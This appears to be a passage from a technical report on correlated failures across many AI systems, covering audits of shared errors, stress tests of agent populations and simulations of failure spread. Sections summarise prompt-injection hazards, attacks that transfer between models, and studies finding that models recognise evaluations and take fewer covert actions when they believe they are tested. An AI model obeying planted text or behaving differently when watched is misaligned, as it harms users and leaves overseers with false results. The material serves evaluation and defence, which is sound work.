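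To calculate β, Ghanem and Al-Bander started from Kohli's finding that nine judges carried about two effective votes. Setting n_eff to 2 gives a ρ of 0.4375. They assumed that each judge misses 10% of faults, and the equations then give π = 4.6%, a = 5.6% and β = 0.46. They point out that IEC 61508 would lead engineers to expect a β between 0.005 and 0.05 for diverse electronic equipment.

Ghanem and Al-Bander explain that the figure of 0.46 is an upper estimate, a point they credit to Taiko Toeda, who replicated their calculations. The miss rate and the correlation fix only the average and variance of the difficulty function, so many difficulty functions fit them. Of these, the common-shock model has the largest possible share of faults that every judge misses. Toeda's alternative is a beta distribution, in which difficulty varies continuously and no fault is certain to be missed by every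 judge. The table also includes a simpler alternative in which θ has only two values.

| | Common shock | Smooth difficulty | θ = 0.49 on 20% of faults, 0 on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge misses | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Two judges both miss | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Three all miss | 4.65% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| Nine all miss | 4.64% | 0.94% | 0.04% |
| More than 65% of a large population misses | 4.6% | 4.1% | Almost never |

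Data on single judges and pairs cannot distinguish the three columns. With 1,000 judges, the common-shock model still predicts that every judge will miss the same fault in 4.6% of cases, while the smooth model predicts only about 0.004%. The two models nearly agree on how often more than 65% of the population would miss a fault. In the last column this almost never happens, so agreement on that figure is not guaranteed.

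The common-shock model appears to overstate π on Kohli's data. The judges were wrong about 32% of the time, not 10%. With that error rate and the measured correlation of 0.39, the equations give a π of about 16%, so all nine judges should have been wrong on at least 16% of the items. They were all wrong on 5.1%. Causes that misled every judge could therefore account for at most about 16% of the average judge's errors (5.1/32), which would limit β to about 0.16. The rest of the correlation came from items that misled several judges but not all of them.

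Even the part of β that is real may not come from shared components. The model assumes that two systems with nothing in common fail independently, but if some faults are harder to detect than others, as a difficulty function assumes, both systems would still tend to miss the hard ones. Replacing every shared component might leave much of the correlation in place. Another limitation is that the judges in Kohli's study classified pairs of sentences, which may be a poor guide to how AI systems perform as auditors.

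Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that nobody can yet estimate π_c for individual components. They propose planting known faults in test agents and having auditors that share more or fewer components with those agents examine them. The test would need groups of at least three auditors from the same model family, because the competing failure models all make the same prediction for pairs.

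## Auditing many deployed systems together

If one employer's software wrongly rejects a job applicant, she can apply to another employer, and a patient who doubts a diagnosis can get a second opinion. Neither remedy works if the next system makes the same mistake. An ecosystem-level audit measures how often this happens by testing all the systems a person might meet. It has four steps:

1. Choose people or cases, ideally a random sample of those the systems handle in practice.
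2. Obtain the outcome from every deployed system that each person would meet.
3. Build a matrix with a row for each case and a column for each system, and enter 1 for a failure and 0 for a success.
4. Count the rows that contain only 1s, and compare the count with the number expected if the systems failed independently.

Each column represents a whole product, including its prompts and filters, regardless of how many instances run it. The audit therefore shows how much different products fail together. An evaluator still needs repeated sampling to find out how much copies of the same product fail together.

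### Systemic failure rate and homogenization ratio

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, defined the two measures that these audits use. The systemic failure rate is the share of people whom every system fails. It is the all-fail rate, W, with products in place of instances. The homogenization ratio divides it by the rate that independence predicts:

H = systemic failure rate / (f₁ × f₂ × … × f_k),

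where f₁ to f_k are the failure rates of the k systems.

Suppose three employers use different screening systems, and each system rejects 10% of qualified applicants. If the systems erred independently, all three would reject 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of them. If the audit finds that all three reject 2%, the ratio of observed to expected joint rejections is 20. Among 1,000 qualified applicants, 20 would get no interview from any of the three employers, instead of the one expected under independence.

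Like ρ, the ratio means little without the rate of joint failure. It also depends on how often each system fails. In this example it cannot exceed 100, because at most 10% of applicants can fail everywhere, but if each system rejected half of them, it could not exceed 4. Adding systems inflates it too. If a fourth system also rejects 10%, including the same 2% that the others all reject, the ratio jumps from 20 to 200 although the share of applicants rejected everywhere is unchanged. Ratios are comparable only between groups with the same number of systems and similar failure rates.

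### Nine commercial systems

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to products from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Baidu and Face++. Three systems read emotions from faces, three recognised spoken commands, and three judged whether a text was positive or negative. The paper used stored predictions on 11 public datasets from 2020 to 2022. On all 11, the three systems failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Multiplying the published error rates gives the expected rates and ratios below.

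| Dataset | Error rates of the three systems | All three wrong | Expected if independent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXPW (faces) | 27%, 35%, 38% | 18.1% | 3.6% | 5 |
| DIGIT (speech) | 22%, 26%, 47% | 12.9% | 2.7% | 5 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 14%, 22%, 48% | 4.3% | 1.4% | 3 |
| WAIMAI (customer reviews) | 11%, 15%, 18% | 6.5% | 0.30% | 22 |
| SHOP (customer reviews) | 8%, 10%, 12% | 3.9% | 0.09% | 43 |
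| FLUENT (speech) | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 1.0% | 0.004% | 260 |

FLUENT has by far the highest ratio but the lowest systemic failure rate. Users of the emotion readers have much more reason to worry, because nearly one face in five is misread by all three systems. The low ratio for IMDB comes from the poor performance of one system, which was wrong on 48% of two-way choices. When a system is that close to guessing, its errors overlap little with those of the others.

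Toups and colleagues also checked whether updates helped the people whom every system failed. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's system corrected about 300 more WAIMAI reviews than it newly got wrong. But among the reviews that both rival systems misjudged, it corrected 78 and newly got 78 wrong, so the systemic failure rate did not change. Across all updates that raised accuracy by at least half a percentage point, only 10% of the improvement came on cases that both other systems got wrong, although these made up 27% of the cases the updated system could have corrected. An auditor therefore can't infer from higher accuracy that fewer people are failed by every system.

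### Shared components or hard cases

A ratio above 1 does not show that shared components caused the failures, because systems also fail together on hard cases. Knowing the cause does not help the person whom every system fails, but the remedy depends on it. For example, replacing a shared component would not fix failures caused by a blurred photograph.

In 2022 experiments, Bommasani and colleagues varied the shared components directly, which nobody can do with closed commercial products. They used credit records of 1,000 Germans and US census records to train models for related tasks, such as predicting whether a person had a job and whether the same person had health insurance. Some groups of models were trained on the same people, and others on different people from the same dataset. Error rates were almost identical, but models trained on the same people generally misclassified more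 of the same individuals. The effect disappeared or reversed in some comparisons and faded as the training sets grew. On the census data, the effect was almost absent when measured across racial groups instead of individuals, so an audit of group averages would have missed most of it.

Sharing a foundation model (a general model that developers adapt to many tasks) had less predictable effects. On celebrity photographs, models built on the image model CLIP shared fewer failures than models trained from scratch, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They suggest that the models trained from scratch had all learned the quirks of one photograph collection. In the language tests, the texts came from different people, so the researchers could compare only gender groups. Outcomes were most alike when developers left the foundation model unchanged and trained only a final layer. But a method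 that left 99.92% of the foundation model's parameters unchanged produced about as much joint failure as one that could change them all, so the amount two systems share does not predict how often they fail together.

For the commercial systems, Toups and colleagues could test only the other explanation, that the cases were hard. They used a dataset of faces in which ten people had labelled each image. The systems failed together more often when the labellers disagreed, so ambiguity explains some of the joint failure. But even when all or nearly all labellers agreed, joint failures were more common than they would be if the systems failed independently. The excess over this expected rate grew with disagreement when measured as a difference, but was largest for the clearest images when measured as a ratio.

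A second test used 656 photographs of skin lesions, with biopsies to show which were malignant. Two dermatologists and two AI models had judged each one. The models failed together about as often as independence predicts on the 356 images that both dermatologists got right, but more often than that on the 155 that both dermatologists got wrong. The models also both succeeded more often than expected on these 155, which Toups and colleagues found puzzling. This follows from the first result, because with two systems the excess of joint successes always equals the excess of joint failures.

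The evidence so far favours hard cases as the explanation for the shared failures, and the dermatologists' own errors coincided even more than the models' did. But on the darkest skin, the models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on the lightest skin 1.5 points less often. The dermatologists showed no significant difference by skin tone, so difficulty for people does not explain the models' pattern. A shortage of dark skin in both models' training data might, although the test did not examine training data.

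Toups and colleagues also asked how much case difficulty would have to vary to produce the commercial results. They divided cases into hard and easy ones and let each system fail independently within each group. The best fit generally made about a quarter of cases hard, with failure rates there about 3.5 times the average, which they considered extreme. No setting they tried can produce a ratio above 25, but SHOP, FLUENT and a third dataset exceed it. Those results require a much smaller set of cases on which all three systems almost always fail. Wrong labels would produce the same pattern. FLUENT has only about 300 recordings on which all three systems fail, so an auditor could listen to them all to check the labels.

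### Audits of hiring in 2026

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, audited real decisions instead of benchmark answers. They obtained records of 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022 from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants by how they play online games. The company's software used conventional classifiers, not language models. The researchers treated "do not recommend" as a rejection because employers seldom look further at those applicants.

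Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation, and among the 522 who applied to exactly ten, 4% (only about 20 people) received none. If every position had rejected half its applicants independently, which is slightly more than the actual average, the figures would have been about 6% and 0.1%. The positions shared several components. Forty-two models served more than one employer, and every position used the same 12 games. Pymetrics also reused an applicant's results for 330 days, so one bad session could hurt almost a year of applications.

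For comparison, the researchers examined an earlier study in which Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large US firms. The rate of total rejection in that study closely matched what independent decisions would produce, which suggests that the excess at pymetrics comes from using a single vendor. But Kline and colleagues had designed their résumés to be equally appealing, so the firms had few strong or weak applicants to agree about. Real applicants differ in ability, so employers who judged them separately and well would still reject many of the same people. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that the pymetrics records contain no independent measure of ability, so there is no way to tell from them how many of the shared rejections were mistakes.

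The result also depends on which systems the auditor assumes each person would encounter. When pymetrics ran 939 of the applicants through 495 of its models, every applicant received at least 52 recommendations. Because nobody applies for 495 kinds of job, the researchers drew applications only from models that had an applicant in common with the models each person had actually faced. Under this restriction, applicants needed 25 applications to reduce their chance of being rejected every time to below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

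Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, applied the method to language models, adapting an exclusion measure that Kim and colleagues had used in simulated hiring. They tested ten models from ten providers, each in a base version trained only to predict text and a post-trained version trained further to follow instructions. Each model read a job vacancy and descriptions of two invented applicants and chose one to interview, 20 times per pair. An applicant counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them less than half the time. The base models excluded 5.6% of applicants and the post-trained models 17.3%. Both applicants in each pair came from the same distribution, so ten independent models would have excluded about 1%.

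Most of that increase came from the post-trained models giving more weight to qualifications, so they agreed more often about which applicant was the better match. One of the two applicants always loses, so a shared rejection is not necessarily an error. To isolate the errors, Bone and colleagues changed only an applicant's name and graduation date. Post-trained models excluded 20.1% of applicants whose graduation dates implied an age of 45 to 58 and 14.5% of otherwise identical applicants aged 22 to 35, a gap that qualifications can't explain. The models were small enough to run on one graphics processor and were tested on short synthetic profiles, so the percentages may not carry over to the products employers use. Other auditors could reuse the design to detect shared errors without having to decide who deserved the job.

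### The dispute over exclusion

The hiring audits treat rejection by every system as a harm. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that shared algorithms make this harm worse. They argue that a fixed number of jobs leaves a fixed number of people without one, and that passing a first screen is usually worth little to someone who doesn't then get the job. On this view, the pymetrics audit counts the wrong event, because the employers presumably filled their positions anyway.

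Hedden and Raghavan also reject the idea that a shared algorithm is necessarily more dangerous for particular groups. One algorithm is more likely to be biased against a group than 90 separate algorithms are to all be biased against it, but separate algorithms can leave people jobless without any of them ranking those people last. In their example, two firms hire in turn from three candidates. If all rankings are equally likely, a given candidate misses out in 2 of the 6 possible shared rankings and in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of separate ones, which is a third of the time in both cases. But if each algorithm is known to put some group at the bottom, sharing one guarantees that a group is shut out, while using separate ones may not. Employers who each picked a different model would do little to protect older applicants from the age bias that Bone and colleagues measured, because post-training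 moved eight of the ten models against those applicants.

The fixed-jobs argument does not apply when three speech systems all fail to understand a speaker, when two diagnostic models both miss a patient's melanoma, or when the insurers reject a valid claim, since rejecting one claim does not make room for another. In these cases, the systemic failure rate measures the harm directly. In hiring, an auditor would need to follow applicants through to job offers to measure the harm.

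Hedden and Raghavan accept that diversity can be valuable as a source of information. They cite a model by Peng and Garg in which many firms rate candidates with equally accurate, independent algorithms. As the number of firms grows, the chance that only the best candidates get jobs approaches 100%, provided very large rating errors are rare enough. They point out that real algorithms make correlated errors, which shrinks this advantage.

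They consider a second version of the objection, about exploration, perhaps the most compelling. In their simulation, 1,000 users take turns choosing between two options, each picking the one with the better record so far. If the better option has an unlucky start, everyone abandons it and its record never recovers. Splitting the users into groups that saw only their own results made the combined record more likely to show which option was better. Shared errors in hiring can last for the same reason, because an applicant whom every system rejects never gets the chance to prove them wrong.

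### Access to systems and outcomes

An auditor can measure joint failure by sending inputs and reading outputs, but tracing it to a shared component requires information that vendors rarely publish. Vendors may also limit the number of queries. An auditor can use fewer by testing the systems one after another and passing on only the failures, because a case that any system gets right cannot be a systemic failure. With 10,000 qualified applicants and three systems that each reject 10%, the first system receives all 10,000 and the others receive at most 1,000 each, for a total of at most 12,000 queries instead of 30,000. The auditor also has to send a random sample of the applicants to the second and third systems, since otherwise their failure rates, and so the independence rate, remain unknown.

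Auditors who use real records avoid query limits, but they must recognise the same person at different employers. The pymetrics researchers could do this because the vendor gave them anonymous applicant numbers under a data agreement.

Vendors may change a system without notice. If one column of the matrix comes from March and another from June, the audit may describe a set of systems that were never deployed at the same time. The auditor should query all systems within the same few days. To detect changes during that period, the auditor should also send a small fixed set of cases at the start and end and compare the answers case by case. Toups and colleagues dropped one speech dataset because it contained conflicting predictions from the same provider for what appeared to be the same recording.

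The correct answers are often the hardest data for an auditor to obtain. Biopsies supplied them for the skin lesions, but no such test exists for job applicants, and a lender never learns whether a rejected borrower would have repaid. A language model asked to decide who was qualified may share the errors the auditor is looking for, as Ghanem and Al-Bander's model of auditors with shared components implies. Suppose all three screening systems wrongly reject the same 20 of 1,000 qualified applicants, and the auditor's model makes the same mistakes. It would label those 20 unqualified and remove them from the audit. Each system's measured error rate would still be about 8%, but the measured systemic failure rate would be zero. Reviewing only the cases on which the systems disagree saves money but misses every systemic failure. People should therefore check a random sample of the applicants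 whom every system rejected, including those whom the auditor's model also considers unqualified.

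## Stress-testing many instances with the same shock

Audits show how often systems fail together on ordinary cases. But a shock such as a faulty update or a severe storm may not happen during the audit, in which case the matrix will have no data on it. In a correlated stress test, the assessor applies the same shock to a sample of the population in a test environment and counts how many members fail.

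### Three sets of runs

The assessor tests configurations. A configuration is one combination of model version, prompt, tools, filter and data sources that an operator actually runs. The test has four steps:

1. Draw configurations at random, giving each a chance in proportion to the number of instances that use it.
2. Run them all on ordinary work with no shock.
3. Apply one shock to all of them, record the failing share, and repeat with each of the other shocks.
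4. Run mixed rounds, in which different configurations receive different shocks, and rotate the shocks until every configuration has met each one equally often.

Comparing the shocked runs with the unshocked ones shows how much harm the shocks do. Comparing shared rounds, where every agent receives the same shock, with mixed rounds shows whether sharing the shock matters. The average failing share is the same in both, because every configuration meets every shock equally often, but the spread between rounds can differ. If the agents are generally fragile, roughly the same share fails in every round, shared or mixed. If they have a common exposure, nearly all of them fail under one shock and few under another, and mixing the shocks evens out the failing share across rounds.

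When the instances run in isolation, one configuration's result can't depend on which shocks the others received, so the assessor can assemble the mixed rounds from the results of the shared-shock runs. Separate mixed runs are necessary only if the instances interact or compete for something, such as a provider's spare capacity.

### Kinds of shock

The inventory of shared components suggests which shocks to apply. For the insurers' claims agents, the main kinds would be:

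| Shock | What the tester changes | What the test can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading shared document | A test copy of the shared library contains a wrong summary of a policy rule | Whether agents check the summary against the policy |
| Faulty model update | A degraded version replaces the current model | How many agents change at once, and how soon staff notice |
| Safety filter that stops working | The filter lets everything through, or deletes harmless evidence | Whether agents notice that something is wrong with their input |
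| Provider outage | The test system blocks calls to one provider | Whether agents wait, guess or switch to a backup |
| Corrupted data feed | Repair prices are missing or out of date | Whether agents reject implausible values |
| Unusual market or emergency | The claims resemble those that follow a great storm | How agents handle cases unlike their usual work |

Testing for an outage requires little sampling, since the inventory already shows which agents would lose their model. The test is still useful for finding shared backups. If all 24 insurers that use Model A switched to Model B during an outage, all 2,000 agents would depend on Model B's provider, which might not have enough capacity. In *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, Milliken and Seers report that in November 2026 the Bank cited recent outages at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services as a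 reason for financial firms not to rely on a single provider of critical software.

### Twenty configurations, five shocks and fifty repeats

Suppose the insurers' regulator draws 20 configurations, 12 using Model A and 8 using Model B. It applies the five shocks in the table other than the outage. Each run is one agent's working day of 40 valid claims, and as before, the agent fails if it wrongly rejects four or more. The regulator runs every combination of configuration and shock 50 times with fresh claims, which makes 20 × 5 × 50 = 5,000 runs. It also makes 1,000 runs without a shock, in which about one agent fails.

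All the failure rates below are hypothetical. For simplicity, configurations that use the same model have the same rate.

| Shock | Model A (12) | Model B (8) | All 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading document | 70% | 20% | 50% |
| Faulty update to Model A | 50% | 0% | 30% |
| Filter deletes photographs | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Corrupted price feed | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Great storm | 5% | 30% | 15% |
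| Average | 46% | 31% | 40% |

With an average failure rate of 40%, the outcome of a single run has a variance of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The regulator can divide this into four parts:

| Source of variation | How to calculate it | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shock | Average squared gap between each shock's failure rate and 40% | 0.113 | 47% |
| Configuration | Average squared gap between each configuration's failure rate and 40% | 0.005 | 2% |
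| Shock and configuration combined | Variance among the 100 cell rates (0.140), minus the two lines above | 0.022 | 9% |
| Sampling noise | Average of p(1 − p) within the 100 cells | 0.100 | 42% |

The first share, 0.47, is also the correlation between the failures of two randomly picked agents when the regulator gives both the same randomly chosen shock, so n_eff cannot exceed about 2.1 however many agents there are. The configuration share is small because neither model is much better than the other overall. The combined share reflects the shocks that affect the two models differently. A second model would help against the misleading document, but not against the filter fault.

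In mixed rounds, the failing share still averages 40% but varies much less. With one run per configuration in each round, the standard deviation is about 34 percentage points when all 20 receive the same shock and 11 points when each receives a shock at random. If the population failed 40% of the time under every shock, the standard deviation would be 11 points in both cases, and the remedy would be better agents. The insurers' most urgent need is a different filter. If the rates hold for all 2,000 agents, the filter fault is the only one of the five that would push failures past the 1,300 mark.

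As in repeated sampling, chance inflates the variance among the observed cell rates. The regulator can correct for this by subtracting the average of p̂(1 − p̂)/49, where p̂ is the observed rate in a cell with 50 repeats. Here the correction is about 0.002. With only five repeats, chance would add about 0.020, almost as much as the true combined effect.

The main weakness is that the shock variance is estimated from only five shocks, and more repeats would not fix this. Without the filter fault, the variance would fall from 0.113 to 0.029 and the correlation from 0.47 to 0.15. The regulator should therefore spend any extra budget on more shocks. It also can't read the results as yearly risks, or calculate an expected shortfall, until it knows from deployment records how often each kind of shock occurs.

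### Sixteen models and four hazards

None of the published studies covered here has used the whole design on deployed systems, but one from September 2026 comes close. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Roy Dipta (2026) gave 16 models 618 tasks in a simulated environment with nine apps. They built one version of each task without hazards, versions with a single hazard, and a version with all the hazards that fitted the task, usually four. Every version of a task had the same instructions and correct result.

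| Hazard | Average of 16 models | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | 92.4% | 92.5% | 92.4% |
| Another person asks for a change to the user's task | 37.7% | 35.4% | 32.8% | 24.9% |
| Text in a record asks for an unrelated action | 62.8% | 87.8% | 80.2% | 85.4% |
| A request requires an app outside the task | 53.6% | 46.9% | 52.9% | 61.1% |
| An error leaves unclear whether an action went through | 56.6% | 88.2% | 79.1% | 76.7% |
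| All combined | 31.3% | 45.8% | 29.5% | 27.5% |

Three models from three companies each complete about 92% of tasks correctly in the clean version, and one hazard raises their failure rates to 65%, 67% and 75%. This suggests a common exposure, but it doesn't show how often all three fail on the same task. Those rates are compatible with joint failure on anything from 7% to 65% of tasks, and independent failures would give 33%. The main results are rates for individual models, so finding the joint failure rate would require comparing the stored runs task by task.

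The evidence about copies of one model is stronger. Thirteen of the models tried every task four times. With all hazards present, GPT-5.6 Sol failed all four attempts on 56% of tasks. If each attempt had failed independently at the model's average rate of 70.5%, that figure would have been 25%. Without hazards, a single attempt failed 7.5% of the time, so all four attempts can't have failed on more than 7.5% of tasks. The hazards must therefore have caused most of the joint failure.

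When the four hazards were tested separately, the drops in average pass rate added up to 67.3 percentage points, but together the hazards lowered it by 38.2. Lia and Roy Dipta infer that different hazards often break the same tasks. But 18.9% of the failures flagged in the combined version appeared in none of the matching single-hazard runs, so an assessor should test shocks both separately and together.

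Lia and Roy Dipta also recorded whether each hazard reached the agent. In the combined version, agents read the planted text in 56% of runs. They obeyed it in 10% of all runs, or about 20% of the runs in which they read it. An assessor who doesn't record exposure could mistake agents that never saw a shock for agents that withstood it.

### Attacks that transfer between models

An attack that works on several models is a deliberate common shock. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), based on a large public competition to make agents misbehave, tested attacks that had succeeded against one model on each of the others. Attacks generally worked best on the model contestants had designed them for, but many transferred. Those found on OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet transferred more effectively than most. According to the paper, the high transfer rates suggest shared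 weaknesses and a risk of correlated failures.

Transfer rates, like other pairwise measures, don't show how often many models fail together. If attacks developed against one model succeed against nine others 30% of the time on average, every attack might work on two or three of the nine, or 30% of the attacks might work on all nine and the rest on none. An assessor therefore has to count how many models each attack defeats.

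*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) comes closer to such a count. In a later competition, the researchers grouped successful attacks with nearly identical wording. The largest group contained 63 attacks and covered 21 of the 41 kinds of misbehaviour tested, across nine models, though each attack did not necessarily work on all nine. The researchers also warn that contestants may have arrived at similar wording because they knew the same techniques. The attacks analysed in both competitions had already succeeded at least once, so the results are a reasonable guide to what a determined attacker could do but would overstate the risk from accidents.

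### Stress tests by financial authorities

In January 2026, the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee called for AI-specific stress tests. According to Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026), the committee wanted the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to help firms prepare for market shocks triggered by automated systems, and it criticised the regulators' "wait and see" approach. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that the regulators can also investigate outside suppliers, including AI and cloud companies, but only after the government brings them into the Critical Third Parties Regime.

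The Bank rejected the criticism in April. Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden wrote to the committee that the Bank was already running simulations, according to CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*. The tests would focus on herding, in which trading agents all sell at once and deepen a fall in prices. The Insider's *Банк Англии смоделировал обвал рынков из-за скоординированного поведения ИИ-агентов* adds that the Bank and its international partners were studying when this behaviour arises and whether changing the agents' objectives could reduce it.

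Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) describes further exercises: an industry simulation in October, a coordination exercise planned for December and a larger test planned for 2027. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reports that the Bank is also considering AI turmoil as one option for its next system-wide scenario. Its current scenario, about private markets, already includes a fall in the value of AI companies.

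| UK exercise | Shock | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| Trading simulations, reported April 2026 | Market stress | Whether AI agents behave alike |
| Industry simulation, October 2026 | Disruption at a global cloud provider | Consequences for financial firms |
| Coordination exercise, December 2026 | Simultaneous incidents involving frontier AI | How authorities coordinate their responses |
| Operational resilience stress test, 2027 | A scenario involving frontier AI | How firms respond and restore services |
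| Private-markets exercise, due to end in 2027 | Deep recession with a fall in AI valuations | The flow of credit to the economy |

Only the trading simulations test for common-mode failure among AI agents. The rest mainly test how people and institutions cope with a disruption, and none of the published descriptions mentions applying the same shock to the AI systems that firms run. Yet the Bank regards shared technology as a growing problem, and its November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says that common technologies and providers are deepening the links across the financial system.

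The FCA has told firms to stress-test their AI systems and plan for failure, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). If each firm invents its own scenarios, nobody can combine the results to calculate what share of systems fail. The regulators could send every firm the same scenarios and ask for separate results for each scenario. Many firms would have agents to test, since 80% of the 105 firms that gave full answers to a survey by the Bank and the FCA had deployed them, although mostly to support decisions that people make.

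### Scenarios nobody thought of

A stress test covers only the shocks its designers thought of, which may not be the most damaging ones. Prompt injection, in which planted text redirects an agent, has received much of the attention in agent security, but it was the least damaging of the four hazards in Lia and Roy Dipta's study. The most damaging was a request from another person to change the task, and none of the earlier benchmarks they reviewed had compared such requests with injected text on the same tasks.

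Small choices in test design also affect the results. Agents failed 3.6% of the tasks they had earlier completed when planted text arrived in an email, and 24.3% when it arrived in a text message. An assessor who tested only email would have concluded that the hazard was minor.

Scenarios can become outdated while an exercise is still running. Claims Journal notes that concerns about AI in finance have widened since the Bank began its private-markets exercise. The AI part of that scenario is about share values and slower development. In *Agents of change* (June 2026), Breeden said of recent advances in AI, "We were surprised this Spring", and told central banks to expect more surprises.

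One remedy is to write at least one fault for every component in the inventory, even the dull ones. Assessors can also work backwards, as banks do in reverse stress tests. The insurers' regulator would start from 1,300 failed agents and ask what could have caused the failures. Scenarios can also come from real events, and the FCA has confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses.

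The regulator should also ask outsiders to write some scenarios without seeing its own. If a much larger share of instances fail under the outsiders' scenarios, the regulator's list is missing something important. Similar failure rates would be weaker evidence that the list is complete, since outsiders who read the same incident reports may overlook the same shocks.

### Models that recognise a test

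Language models can often tell a test from real use. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to classify 1,000 prompts and transcripts. Given one test and one real conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Models were better at recognising tests of agents than tests of chat. Recognising a test can also change how models behave. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* that models took fewer covert actions when they believed they were being evaluated. Newer models may well be better at recognising tests.

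If a model recognises the test and behaves differently, the assessment itself has a common-mode error. Suppose Model A recognises the misleading document as part of a test and becomes more careful, so its failure rate falls from 70% to 10%. The regulator would measure a failing share of 14% and expect 280 of the 2,000 agents to fail, but 1,000 would fail in real use. The test would underestimate the failure rate for all 12 configurations that use Model A. Adding repeats would narrow the interval around the 14% estimate without correcting it.

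The unshocked control does not remove this error, because agents that almost never fail on ordinary work have no room to improve there. Extra caution would show up only in the shocked runs. The error should be smaller for shocks that remove information. An agent that recognises the filter test still can't see the deleted photographs, although it might refer the claim to a person instead of rejecting it.

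Lia and Roy Dipta's results may show a hint of this problem. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 45.6% of tasks when the only hazard was another person's request, but 56.0% when all the hazards were present. Several odd messages together may have made the model more suspicious. But agents may also have been less likely to read the request, so the result does not prove recognition.

The best protection is to make the test differ from real work only in the shock. The insurers could give test agents copies of live claims, alter one shared component and hold back the decisions. The regulator should compare individual claim decisions in the unshocked runs with deployment records for the same configurations. If agents wrongly reject 1% of valid claims at work but 0.2% in the unshocked runs, it should not trust the shocked results. It can also search the agents' written reasoning for remarks about being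 tested, but finding none would prove little, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

Real outages and faulty updates provide a further check, because they are not exercises that a model could detect and respond to differently. If the test predicted that 14% of agents would fail during a particular fault, and half of them fail when it really happens, the regulator should set aside the test's other estimates for that model until it finds out why.

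## Simulating many instances at once

A stress test on isolated agents can't show what happens when they read one another's messages, wait for the same staff or trade in the same market. It also covers only a few dozen configurations, while the insurers run 2,000 agents. Simulation can help with both problems, but its three kinds differ greatly in cost and in what they can show.

The cheapest kind draws random failures from a failure model that the assessor has already fitted. For each simulated day, a program:

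1. draws whether a shock occurs and which component it affects
2. sets each agent's failure probability under that shock
3. draws whether each agent fails
4. records the failing share.

After simulating a million days, the assessor can estimate expected shortfall or the chance of passing the 65% mark. Simulation handles the insurers' overlapping groups more easily than formulas do, because the program applies each shock to whichever agents use the faulty component. But it adds no information beyond the fitted model. If several models fit the data equally well but give different estimates of joint failure, as three did for the AI judges, simulating a million days from each will only reproduce those differences.

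A replay runs real models on recorded work. The assessor stores each claim with the documents, tool responses and filter settings the original agents had. Many fresh copies then process each claim, as in repeated sampling, and the assessor can use the resulting table of real failures as the source of the difficulty function for the first method. However, the recorded surroundings do not react to what the copies do. If a copy requests a document that the original agent never opened, the recording contains no response. If 1,000 copies refer claims to staff in the same hour, the recorded staff still reply within minutes.

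In a live population, agents affect one another. The assessor gives each agent its own memory, decides which agents can read which messages, and runs the population with and without a shock. The logs show how the share of failing agents changes over time and which agents influenced which. The assessor has to rerun the whole population for every new condition, because a change in one agent can alter what all the others do.

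| Method | Claims that models must process for one day of 2,000 agents | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws | None | Working out what a fitted model implies for a large population |
| Replay | 80,000, with results that can be reused | Finding which inputs make many copies fail |
| Live population | 80,000 in every run, plus messages | Finding out whether failures spread or grow |

Some simulators replace most model calls with rules to save money. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) describes a market with 500 institutions and 1,000 traders who act at random, run for the equivalent of 20 years. Its AI agents receive correlated signals and its human agents receive independent ones. In *Shared Perception, Individual Decisions* (2026), each cohort of simulated investors shares one reading of the market, and individuals differ in how closely they follow it and how strongly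 they react. Both designs are reasonable for studying markets, but an assessor can't use them to find out how similar real agents are, because the designers chose how similar the simulated agents would be.

### When failures spread

Let R be the average number of further instances that each failed instance compromises while nearly all the others still work. If an agent's messages reach 20 others and each reader has a 6% chance of repeating the error, R is 1.2. When R is below 1, each round of failures is smaller than the last and the outbreak soon ends. Above 1, it can reach a large share of the population, S, which solves

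S = 1 − exp(−RS).

The right-hand side comes from the chance that an instance escapes the outbreak. On average, RS failure-carrying links from the outbreak would reach it, and in a large random network the chance that none does is exp(−RS). Nagaraj and Lee apply this standard result to networks of AI agents and check it with random draws for 4,000 agents. S is about 31% at R = 1.2 and 80% at R = 2, which would mean about 630 and 1,590 failures among the insurers' 2,000 agents. For a single initial failure to spread past the 65% mark, R would have to be above about 1.6.

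In this kind of network, the chance that one random failure starts a large outbreak is also S, so at R = 1.2 about 69% of initial failures don't start one. An assessor who ran a live population once would probably see no large outbreak, and would need eight runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

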